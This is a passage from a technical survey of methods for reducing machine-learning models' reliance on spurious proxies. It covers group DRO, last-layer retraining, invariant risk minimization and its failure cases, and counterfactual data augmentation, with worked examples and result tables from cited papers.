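Regularization alone greatly lowered accuracy on the worst group. When regularization prevents a network from fitting every example, training on the average loss reduces accuracy most on the smallest group. Group DRO changes which examples the network fits poorly, but it needs regularization to have this effect. On a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognize blond hair and gender was the proxy, group DRO and training on the average loss both scored 41.1% on the worst group under standard settings.

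After more tuning, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% for fixed weights and 91.4% for group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% with ordinary training to 93.5% with group DRO. Some loss is expected, because the background helps on images where it matches the bird.

Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high loss, whatever the cause, so it is not adjustment in the strict sense. A group of blurry photographs would gain weight just as a group where the shortcut fails would. Group DRO reduces reliance on a proxy only to the extent that this reliance causes the worst group's high loss.

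### Retraining only the last layer

All of these methods try to change what the whole network learns. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that this may be unnecessary. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. It scored only 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test images, but 94% when the birds stood on plain gray. The network had learned to recognize the birds and was letting the background overrule them. (It had already been trained on a large general image collection, which probably helped.)

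Their method keeps the trained network and replaces only its last layer, which combines the features into a final score. They fit the new layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group, and only this set needs group labels. On Waterbirds, the method reached 92.9% accuracy on the worst group and 94.2% on average.

The method cannot recover a feature that the network never learned. In another experiment, each image had a handwritten digit in its top half and a photograph of a car or truck below. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the researchers could not reliably distinguish cars from trucks using the network's features.

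Some researchers had reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the new data were as unbalanced as the old. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the balance of the old and new data separately and found clear gains only when the new data were better balanced. The benefit thus comes mainly from the same rebalancing as before, applied to a part of the network that takes less compute to train. For models that learn their features without labels, *Views Can Be Deceiving* (2024) found that fitting the last layer on balanced data was not enough.

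### Scarce data and larger models

The Waterbirds results and much of the recent evidence come from small networks. Hill and colleagues, for example, used ResNet-50 and BERT, an image network and a language network from the 2010s. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested more realistic conditions, with little data and a proxy that agreed with the label 98% of the time. With balanced labels, that leaves an effective sample size of about 8% of the data. Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. The validation data contained so few examples where the proxy and label disagreed that even choosing the methods' settings became unreliable.

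Researchers have applied the mathematics of group DRO to language models, but with different groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups problems by features such as difficulty when training models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) groups data by source. Both methods are meant to even out performance across groups, and neither paper tests whether its method breaks the link between a label and a named proxy.

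Increasing model size alone does not seem to remove the need for a correction. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) reaches that conclusion from an audit of 194 models. In one instruction-following test in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), raising the spurious correlation in the preference data from 10% to 90% lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42.4% to 38.2% and a 3-billion-parameter model's from 37.4% to 35.8%.

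A bigger obstacle for large models may be the number of proxies. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that each group has fewer examples as developers correct for more spurious correlations. Two labels and ten yes-or-no proxies already produce 2,048 groups, many of which will be empty. Methods that infer the groups can save labeling work, but they cannot supply examples for the empty groups.

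## When does invariance across data environments pick out the intended feature?

Reweighting and group DRO require a record of the proxy for every training example. Invariance methods need only a record of the environment each example came from, such as a hospital, a year or a camera. They rely on the invariance principle, which is that causes predict their effects in the same way in every environment and proxies do not. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that developers usually lose the record of environments when they shuffle data from different sources together.

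### Testing every set of variables

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the principle into a statistical test. Their method, invariant causal prediction, starts with a target variable and a list of variables that might cause it. In its basic form it has three steps:

1. For every subset of the candidate variables, fit a linear regression that predicts the target from that subset.
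2. Test whether the coefficients and the variance of the errors are the same in every environment, and reject the subset if they differ.
3. Report only the variables that appear in every subset that survives.

Suppose two hospitals want to predict how long patients will stay. Severity of illness affects the length of stay, which affects the bill. In both hospitals, the stay equals severity plus random variation with a variance of 1, and the bill equals the stay plus billing noise. Severity varies more among hospital B's patients than hospital A's (a variance of 4 instead of 1), and hospital B's billing is noisier (also 4 instead of 1). With these invented numbers and unlimited data, the regressions give these results.

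| Variables used | Best prediction at A | Best prediction at B | Error variance at A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | the average | the average | 2 and 5 | Reject |
| Severity | 1 × severity | 1 × severity | 1 and 1 | Accept |
| Bill | 0.67 × bill | 0.56 × bill | 0.67 and 2.22 | Reject |
| Both | 0.5 × severity + 0.5 × bill | 0.8 × severity + 0.2 × bill | 0.5 and 0.8 | Reject |

Using both variables gives the smallest errors at each hospital, so an ordinarily trained model would rely partly on the bill. Only a model that uses severity alone passes the test.

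If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, there is at least a 95% probability that every variable on the final list is a true cause. This is because the list contains only variables that appear in every surviving subset, so if the set of true causes survives, every variable on the list belongs to it.

To keep this guarantee, the method may return a short or empty list. With a single environment, the empty set always counts as invariant, so the method makes no causal claims. Researchers don't need to know which variables differ between the environments or why. Peters and colleagues also allow them to create environments by splitting one dataset, as long as the target does not affect the variable used to split it. If the target is length of hospital stay, for example, researchers could split patients by year of admission but not by the size of the bill. Mildly ill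 patients with large bills are mostly those who stayed unusually long, so splitting by bill changes the relation between severity and stay.

### When the environment changes the label

The guarantee also requires that no environment intervenes on the target itself. If hospital B sent everyone home two days early, the same severity would predict a shorter stay at B than at A, and the test would reject severity, the true cause.

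An example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows that even a change in the amount of noise is enough to make the test pick the wrong feature. Like the hospital case, it has a cause, a target and an effect of the target. The cause and the noise in the target both have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the noise in the effect has variance 1 in both. Predicting the target from the cause alone leaves error variances of 10 and 20. Predicting it from the effect alone leaves 0.95 and 0.98, and the coefficients are also nearly equal. With 200 cases per environment, the test would usually reject both sets of features that leave out the effect and accept both that include it, so it would report the effect as the cause. With far more data, it would reject every set.

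Something similar could easily happen with training data for AI systems. If two teams of annotators apply different standards, the intended feature predicts the label differently in each team's data, and an invariance-based method may discard it.

### Learning invariant features

Invariant causal prediction is impractical for images or text. Twenty candidate variables have more than a million subsets, and an image has many thousands of pixels, none of which causes the label by itself. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), which learns the features and tests their invariance at the same time.

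IRM divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Let R_e be the average loss in environment e. The objective has two levels:

minimize over Φ and w: Σ R_e(w∘Φ), summed over the training environments,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier has a lower loss than w on the features Φ.

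The outer level optimizes for accurate predictions, while the inner level requires one classifier to be the best possible in every environment. If Φ included the hospital bill, each hospital would have a different best classifier, and the constraint would fail. The constraint concerns only the average label for given features, so it still holds under the change in noise that made the earlier test give the wrong answer. It fails if the average itself changes, for example because a hospital sends everyone home early.

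Solving this problem exactly would mean finding the best classifier for every environment each time the representation changes. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a version called IRMv1, in which Φ produces the prediction directly and w is just a number fixed at 1:

minimize over Φ: Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²].

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is a penalty, which is zero if multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the loss in that environment. A predictor that is too confident in one environment and not confident enough in another therefore incurs a penalty in both. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

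### Colored MNIST

To test IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from a standard set of handwritten digits. They labeled each digit by whether it is below 5 and flipped a random 25% of the labels, so shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. They then colored each digit red or green. Color matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

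Ordinary training picks color because color is the better predictor in both training environments. In the pooled data, color is right 85% of the time. When shape and color point to different labels, color is right in 65% of cases. Training on the worst environment would not help either, since color beats shape in each environment and in every mixture of the two. (Group DRO avoided this problem on Waterbirds because it used the proxy to define its groups.)

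With half the squared error as the loss and labels of +1 and −1, the best predictor that uses only color outputs 0.7 for one color and −0.7 for the other. The ideal outputs for color would be ±0.8 in one environment and ±0.6 in the other, so the slopes that the IRMv1 penalty squares are −0.07 and +0.07. The best predictor that uses only shape outputs ±0.5, which is ideal in both environments, so its slopes are zero. Summed over the two environments, the ordinary loss is 0.51 for color and 0.75 for shape. The penalty for color is only 0.0098 × λ because the two environments are similar, so shape has the lower total only if λ is above about 24.5.

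In the experiment, IRM greatly reduced the network's reliance on color.

| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

However, the comparison favored IRM. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that IRM's settings were the ones that worked best when the evaluation included the test environment, while the settings for ordinary training were arbitrary. When they repeated the experiment with a squared loss and many random settings, IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss than ordinary training. But the IRMv1 network with the best results in the training environments did worse at test than always predicting zero.

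### How many environments are enough?

Two environments were enough for Colored MNIST because it has a single proxy. With several proxies, a model can combine them so that their variations cancel out. Suppose a model must tell cows from camels, and cow photographs tend to be greener and darker. In one country, the average difference between the two animals is 2 units of greenness and 1 of darkness. In another, it is 1 unit of greenness and 2 of darkness. Neither proxy is invariant, but greenness plus darkness differs by 3 units in both countries. If the amount of noise is also the same, the sum passes the invariance test. In a third country with a difference of 2 units in each proxy, the sum would differ by 4 units and fail the test. No other weighting of the two proxies would pass in all three countries.

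Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a general version of this. In their setup, the label comes with normally distributed features, some with a fixed relationship to the label and others with a relationship that varies between environments. If the input is a linear mixture of these features and the learned representation is also linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more environments than varying features. With fewer or equally many environments, the best solution to the IRM problem relies on varying features and has a lower loss than the invariant predictor, so better optimization leads away from the invariant predictor. Under further conditions, there is a solution that uses only the varying features and makes fewer training errors than the invariant predictor.

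This requirement is hard to meet for images or text. The background of a photograph alone can vary in many ways, and few datasets come from more than a handful of distinct sources.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues reach a still more pessimistic result. They construct a predictor that ignores the proxies on inputs that resemble the training environments but uses them on all others. With 1,000 proxy features, one version differs from the invariant predictor on at most about 3 in 100 trillion training examples, so its penalty is tiny. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model on nearly every input. If the proxies' links to the label are reversed strongly enough there, it is wrong more than 97% of the time.

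Like the lemma about agents with two possible goals, this theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that training would find it. Few networks would learn a rule this contrived by accident. But the result does show that a near-zero penalty can guarantee invariance in new environments only if the training environments already cover the range of conditions the model will meet. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that ordinary training should do just as well in that case.

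### What the penalty fails to detect

IRMv1 can fail even with a single proxy and unlimited data. Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two yes-or-no inputs, shape and color, and changed how often each predicts the label. In their version, shape predicts the label 90% of the time in both training environments, while color predicts it 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Shape is the better predictor in both environments, and the two-level version of IRM correctly uses shape alone, but IRMv1 with a very large λ does not.

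The best predictors in this setting are weighted sums of the two inputs. The test loss below is for an environment where color matches the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Weight on shape | Weight on color | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| IRM, two-level version | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The penalty thus increased the reliance on color. The penalty measures only whether scaling all the predictions by the same factor would reduce the loss, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In the environment where color is right 75% of the time, the IRMv1 predictor outputs 0.96 when shape and color agree, although the average label there is 0.93. When they disagree, it outputs 0.29 and the average is 0.50. The predictor is overconfident in the first case and underconfident in the second, and these errors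 cancel, so the slope is exactly zero. Kamath and colleagues show that adding more environments of this kind would not help, because IRMv1 produces the same predictor however many there are, as long as color is right more than 72% of the time in each.

In trained networks the damage was milder. On images with these percentages, IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss.

A network can also evade the constraint by representing the environments differently, because the constraint compares examples from different environments only if they receive the same representation. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a version of Colored MNIST in which 90% of images in one environment have the first label, against 10% in the other, and the colors also differ between environments. A network can then infer the environment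 from the color and predict the label from the environment, leaving no shared representations for the constraint to compare. IRM's accuracy fell sharply once color became a stronger guide than shape. Balancing the labels within each environment did not fix this, but pushing images with the same label toward similar representations in both environments helped considerably.

Useful environments therefore have to differ enough to change the proxy's relationship to the label, but not so much that a network can treat them as separate tasks. If that relationship never changes, as with the wall in the original CoinRun levels, developers can't use invariance to rule out the proxy, however they sort the data into environments.

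### The comparison with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on the original IRM paper, tested how much invariance methods help on more realistic data in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They built DomainBed, a testbed with seven multi-environment datasets, nine algorithms and three ways of choosing each algorithm's settings. Ordinary training, when carefully implemented, reached state-of-the-art performance across all the datasets.

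The choice of settings is part of the explanation. Developers do not have data from the environment they are preparing for, so they normally choose settings using data held back from the training environments. The proxy still works on that data, so a network that relies on it scores well. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) suggests that this may have lowered the scores of many methods on DomainBed. If so, the methods could do better with well-chosen settings, but developers face the same difficulty in choosing them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a way of choosing its settings is incomplete.

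The results also depend on the dataset. In Colored MNIST, a proxy predicts the label better than the intended feature does in training, and its correlation with the label then reverses at test time. In many image collections, the environments differ mainly in style or scenery. People also label most images by looking at them, so the image nearly determines the label, and that relation hardly changes between environments. "Invariant Risk Minimization" acknowledges that ordinary training has a good chance of succeeding in such cases. If some predictor makes no errors in any environment, driving the training error to zero in enough varied environments leads toward that predictor. Guo and colleagues offer another explanation, that the high-dimensional representations in DomainBed rarely overlap between environments.

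DomainBed is therefore strong evidence that invariance penalties help little on typical image benchmarks, but weaker evidence about cases where a proxy is known to be strong and to vary in strength.

### Better penalties

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, attribute IRMv1's failure to its indirect approach. IRMv1 requires each environment to meet its own condition, but the quantities in that condition can differ between environments, so meeting it everywhere does not make anything invariant. They propose a reciprocal penalty, MRI, that compares the environments directly. MRI holds the average output for a given label constant across environments, whereas IRM does this for the average label given an output. The practical version of MRI requires the average of output times label to be the same in every environment.

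In the two-input example where IRMv1 failed, this average for the IRMv1 predictor is 0.70 in one environment and 0.67 in the other, so MRI rejects that predictor. Only a predictor with no weight on color passes. For linear problems, Huh and Baidya prove that MRI removes every proxy if there are more environments than proxy features and the environments are varied enough. The theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues requires the same number of environments, but Huh and Baidya's result does not depend on normally distributed features.

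On the original Colored MNIST, MRI reached a test accuracy of 63% with a simple penalty and 65% with a more careful method of enforcing the constraint. IRMv1 scored 23% and 66%, so optimization caused much of its trouble there. Accuracy can also hide partial reliance on color. On a version where shape was right 90% of the time, IRMv1 with the careful method scored 91% and MRI scored 90%, but IRMv1's test loss was 0.47 and MRI's was 0.29. A model that gives shape more weight than color makes the same yes-or-no decisions as one that uses shape alone, even though color still affects its confidence.

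MRI has stricter requirements. The frequency of each label and the distribution of the intended feature must be the same in all environments, which would exclude two hospitals with different rates of pneumonia. MRI also did not perform significantly better than ordinary training on two realistic image collections, VLCS and Terra Incognita.

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) addresses the problem of environments that are too similar. It proves that when the training loss is low enough, the IRMv1 penalty must also be low. A large network can therefore rely on a proxy and memorize its exceptions while incurring little penalty, just as it can make the weights in causal adjustment ineffective.

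Their remedy extrapolates beyond the training environments by combining them with weights that sum to one but may be negative. On Colored MNIST, counting the 80% environment twice and subtracting the 90% environment once gives an imaginary environment in which color is right 70% of the time. One version trains the model on the imaginary environment with the highest penalty. Another adds the variance of the penalties across environments to the training objective, and was more stable in large networks. The table shows the second version's test accuracy on four image datasets.

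| Dataset | Ordinary training | IRMv1 | IRMv1 with variance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 30.9% | 64.7% | 68.1% |
| Colored FashionMNIST | 28.4% | 74.3% | 74.8% |
| PACS | 76.7% | 75.5% | 75.9% |
| VLCS | 57.7% | 58.4% | 58.4% |

The invariance methods more than double accuracy on the first two datasets, which have an artificial color proxy. They make hardly any difference on PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and VLCS (photographs from several collections), where the environments differ in other ways. This matches the DomainBed results and suggests that better penalties have not changed the basic pattern.

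Pretrained features could make part of the problem easier. If a network already represents the intended feature well, as Kirichenko and colleagues' bird network did, an invariance method only has to choose among existing features, which is closer to the linear case. But an image network like ResNet-50 passes 2,048 features to its last layer. If only 50 independent directions among them carried proxies, the linear theorem would still require more than 50 environments.

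### Do causes transfer better?

All of this assumes that a model will do better in new environments if it relies only on causes. However, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) found that predictors restricted to causes need not transfer better than predictors that use every available feature.

In Colored MNIST, for example, a model that follows color is more accurate than the invariant model, which follows shape, in any new environment where color matches the label more than 75% of the time. Similarly, if hospitals or years differ only moderately, discarding a useful proxy lowers accuracy without any benefit.

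One answer is that invariance is meant to limit loss in the worst environment, not to improve accuracy in a typical new one. Arjovsky and colleagues define their goal as minimizing the highest loss across all environments, including unobserved ones. For that purpose, a predictor that scores 75% everywhere is better than one that scores 85% in most environments and 10% in a few. Which predictor a developer should prefer depends on how much the proxy's link could change, and past data may not reveal this.

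Invariance does not always identify the predictor with the lowest worst-case loss. Kamath and colleagues constructed a family of environments with two inputs, each of which has an invariant relation to the label. Predicting from the first input gives the same loss in every environment, while predicting from the second gives a lower loss in some environments and a higher one in others. If the training data come only from environments where the second input does better, IRM produces a predictor that uses it, even though its worst-case loss across the family is higher.

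For designers who care about a model's reasons, a model that follows color is doing the wrong thing even where color predicts better. But a feature can be a cause without being the intended one. An insurance limit may cause patients to leave the hospital early, and may do so in the same way at every hospital. Invariant causal prediction would then correctly list the limit as a cause of the length of stay, but a hospital that wants advice on how long patients should stay would not want a model to rely on it.

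## How does training on counterfactual examples work?

Counterfactual training adds examples in which a proxy no longer accompanies the right answer, usually by editing existing examples. Causal adjustment and invariance methods work with the examples developers already have, so neither can separate the proxy from the right answer if the two always occur together in those examples.

### Two kinds of edit

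Suppose a classifier judges whether film reviews are positive or negative, and most reviews of horror films in its training data are negative. The intended feature is the reviewer's opinion, and the genre is a proxy. An editor can change either one in a review.

| Version | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | This horror film has a dull script, and I gave it 2 out of 10. | Negative |
| Opinion changed | This horror film has a gripping script, and I gave it 9 out of 10. | Positive |
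| Genre changed | This romantic film has a dull script, and I gave it 2 out of 10. | Negative |

Each edited version forms a counterfactual pair with the original. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) describes label-flipping edits as a remedy for models that react too little to changes in the input, and label-preserving edits as a remedy for models that react too much.

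Counterfactual examples can break a spurious correlation between genre and opinion in reviews, whether editors change the opinion or the genre. Say the data contain 100 horror reviews, 90 of them negative, and 100 romance reviews, 10 of them negative. If editors reverse the opinion in all 200 and add the edited copies to the data, each genre has 100 negative and 100 positive reviews. Changing the genre in all 200 instead produces the same totals.

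The two kinds of edit require different knowledge, however. To flip a label, an editor must recognize everything in the text that expresses the opinion, but nobody has to name the proxies, because any proxy the editor leaves alone will appear equally often with both labels. A label-preserving edit can leave the opinion as it is, but someone must name the proxy, and the edit removes only that one.

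### Reviews rewritten by people

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to revise 2,500 film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Each revision took about five minutes and earned the worker 65 cents. After checking the results, the researchers had 2,440 pairs of original and revised reviews, 1,707 of them for training.

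To reverse a review's opinion, some workers swapped adjectives or changed the rating. Others added sarcastic quotation marks, or implied disappointment by writing that something was "supposed" to be fantastic. When two workers edited the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only about 26% on average, so there were evidently many ways to reverse an opinion.

The table shows the accuracy of a simple model that uses word frequencies and of the language network BERT.

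| Training reviews | Word model, original reviews | Word model, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The word model trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on the revised ones. It had learned to treat "horror" as a negative word and "romantic" as a positive one. Editors had no reason to change such words, so these appeared with both labels in the combined data and lost their influence. The last two rows give the fairest comparison because they have the same number of reviews. In those rows, the revised reviews lowered BERT's score by 1.7 points on original text and raised it by 9 points on revised text.

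Part of that gain could come from the models learning the workers' style of editing. But the combined data also raised BERT's accuracy on text from other sources, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across five types of model and these three sources, accuracy was higher with the combined data in 14 of 15 comparisons.

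Kaushik and colleagues also found that BERT could tell original reviews from revised ones with 77.3% accuracy. In principle, a model could therefore still use genre to predict sentiment, by linking a genre to one sentiment in original reviews and to the opposite sentiment in revised ones.

### When edits leave out part of the intended feature

The results were less encouraging for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a more extensively pretrained relative of BERT, on 8,300 counterfactual examples that Kaushik and colleagues had collected for this task. On sentences from other sources, it did no better than the same network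 trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. It did worse when the hypothesis ended with an irrelevant negation. One reason may be that edited sentences mostly repeat the originals, so the counterfactual data contained about 30% fewer distinct four-word sequences than the ordinary data.

Joshi and He give a deeper explanation, using an example in which the premise describes a woman next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" produces a contradiction, but so does changing "two" to "three". If editors always change the verb, the number stays the same while the label flips. The number then looks like a proxy, so the model may learn to ignore it.

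They show this in a linear model whose features are noisy signals of the label. In an example with invented numbers, four intended features are equally informative and one proxy is twice as strong as any of them. Each intended feature averages ±0.5 and the proxy averages ±1, with the sign given by the label, and every feature has noise with variance 1. Least-squares training on unlimited data produces these weights and accuracies.

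| Training data | Weight on the first intended feature | Weight on each of the other three | Weight on the proxy | Accuracy if the proxy becomes noise | Accuracy if the proxy reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 76% | 50% |
| With edits to the first feature only | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 69% | 69% |
| With edits to all four features | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 84% | 84% |

Both kinds of editing remove the proxy completely, but partial editing also removes three quarters of the intended signal. Whether partial editing is better than no editing depends on what happens to the proxy after training. Joshi and He prove that if the proxy becomes noise, a model trained on partial edits can be further from the ideal model than one trained on unedited data.

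Their experiments on real text showed the same pattern. They sorted the human edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time. After training on edits that only inserted words, it scored 79.3% on new edits of that type. It did worse than a network trained on ordinary data on edits that replaced words (67.8% against 75.2%) and on edits involving negation (55.0% against 69.3%). With the amount of data held fixed, including more types of edit improved accuracy on text from other sources. Adding more human edits of the existing types helped much less, and beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary data worked better.

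Adding "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction, so the editors also strengthened an existing proxy. Negation words predicted contradiction even more strongly in the counterfactual data than in the original. On test sentences where negation did not mean contradiction, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6%.

Larger rewrites might avoid some of these problems because they vary more of the text. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated looser counterfactuals for sentiment classification, and in some settings training on these worked better than training on minimal edits written by people. But looser edits also create more opportunities for accidental changes.

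### Counterfactual invariance

Label-preserving edits are meant to produce a model whose output stays the same when only the proxy changes. Veitch, D’Amour and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give this property a formal definition. Let X be a text, Z a feature that should not matter, and X(z) the text that would have existed if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that a predictor f gives the same output for every such version of a text:

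f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) whichever two values z and z′ are compared,

except possibly in cases with probability zero.

Ordinary data contain only one version of each text, so nobody can directly check whether a predictor meets this definition. But if the data record Z, developers can check for a statistical pattern that every counterfactually invariant predictor must show. The pattern depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

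**The label causes the text.** A reviewer's star rating shapes what the reviewer writes. Let Z be the film's genre. An invariant model uses only the parts of the text that genre does not affect. It may still give horror films lower scores on average, because their ratings are lower. Among reviews with the same rating, however, those parts of the text have the same distribution in every genre, so the predictions must too:

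f(X) is independent of Z given Y, where Y is the label.

**The text causes the label.** Readers vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it. Let Z be the review's sentiment. People who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothes, and book buyers may also vote more generously, so the type of product is a confounder. Veitch and colleagues assume that the parts of the text unaffected by sentiment are also statistically unrelated to it. Predictions based on those parts must then have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews:

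f(X) is independent of Z.

This need not hold among reviews with the same number of votes. The votes are a collider, since both the text and the type of product affect them, so comparing reviews with equal votes can create a link between the text and the sentiment. (If the link between Z and Y comes from how developers selected the data and not from a confounder, the first condition applies instead, provided that the link is purely spurious.)

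Training can enforce either condition by penalizing the distance between the distributions of predictions for different values of Z. The overall penalty measures this distance across all examples, and the within-label penalty measures it among examples with the same label.

The wrong penalty can increase a model's dependence on the proxy. Suppose that 80 of 100 horror reviews and 20 of 100 romance reviews are negative. A perfect model calls 80% of the horror reviews and 20% of the romance reviews negative, so it incurs the overall penalty even though it ignores genre. A model that ignores genre can avoid the penalty only by treating negative and positive reviews alike, which amounts to guessing. To do better without incurring the penalty, a model has to use genre. For example, it could judge every horror review correctly but call 60 positive romance reviews negative, for an overall accuracy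 of 70%.

Veitch and colleagues saw a similar effect in BERT models trained on Amazon reviews. One task was to predict whether a product was tagged as clothing, where the label causes the text. The overall penalty made these predictions more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives, while the within-label penalty made them less sensitive. The overall penalty worked better for predicting helpfulness votes. In the training data for that task, positive sentiment went with a "helpful" label only 30% of the time. When this rose to 80% in the test data, a model trained without a penalty did worse than chance, while the overall penalty prevented much of the decline.

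Meeting the condition does not guarantee counterfactual invariance. Changing the genre could raise the scores of half the reviews and lower those of the other half by the same amount, leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Counterfactual invariance can also be too strict. An enthusiastic customer may write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful, but a model that must be invariant to sentiment cannot use the extra detail.

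### Why an edited text is only an approximation

A true counterfactual of the horror review is what the same person would have written after enjoying the film. That review might have been longer or discussed different scenes. An editor sees only the original text and changes the words that seem to express the opinion, so the result depends on the editor's judgment of what else should have changed.

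Language models can write such edits cheaply, but they make two kinds of errors. One is leaving part of the intended feature unchanged. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows a film review that GPT-4o rewrote from negative to positive. The rewrite calls the film the best instead of the worst but still gives it a 2. Training a classifier on this review with a positive label would teach it that a rating of 2 is weak evidence of the reviewer's opinion.

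The other kind of error is to change something unrelated. Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever it was supposed to change. Suppose that a dataset has 500 negative and 500 positive reviews, with typos in 40% of each, and that a language model adds a positive rewrite of every negative review, correcting the typos as it does so. Half the reviews with typos are still negative, but only 27% of those without typos are, so the absence of typos has become a new proxy for a positive label. Rewriting in both directions would remove this correlation, because rewrites without typos would then appear with both labels.

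Reber and colleagues correct for such changes by rewriting twice. They turn a negative review positive, turn the result negative again, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so the effect of fixing typos cancels out. This works if the unrelated changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect simply adds to that of the intended feature. Reber and colleagues designed the method to measure what reward models respond to, but developers could build training pairs the same way. Rewriting twice would not fix the leftover rating of 2.

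Imperfect edits can still be useful. *VoirDire* (2026) uses rewrites to find irrelevant influences on language models that act as judges. It separates the change in a judge's score into the intended effect, the effects of accidental changes to the content, the effects of other unintended changes, and noise. Its analysis suggests that the errors need to be small relative to the intended effect.

### Counterfactuals written by models

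Recent studies have automated both the editing and the checking. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) first searched for two-word phrases that predict the label in natural language inference, such as "nobody is", which occurred only in contradictions. GPT-5 mini then rewrote the premise to change the label while the hypothesis, including the phrase, stayed the same. Two language models had to approve each edit.

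After training on the resulting pairs, a small network got both versions right in 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary examples fell from 89.4% to 84.1%. When ordinary examples, freshly sampled for each pass, made up half the training data, it fell only to 88.4%. The test pairs came from the same editing process as the training pairs and targeted the same kind of phrase, so this experiment does not address Joshi and He's concern about other types of edit.

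*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) trained classifiers with generated edits and tested them on counterfactuals written by people. To make each edit, a language model revises a text repeatedly until an existing classifier changes its prediction. The table shows the trained classifiers' accuracy when the edits came from a 7-billion-parameter model. For natural language inference, the edits changed the hypothesis, and guessing would score about 33%.

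| Added training data | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, human-edited | Inference, original | Inference, human-edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 50.1% | 40.9% | 33.9% |
| Human edits | 92.7% | 91.3% | 58.4% | 57.0% |
| iFlip, with feedback on influential words | 93.1% | 90.1% | 39.4% | 36.0% |
| iFlip, with feedback on confidence | 87.9% | 71.1% | 44.1% | 36.9% |
| CGG, an earlier single-pass method | 61.4% | 70.8% | 32.8% | 33.4% |

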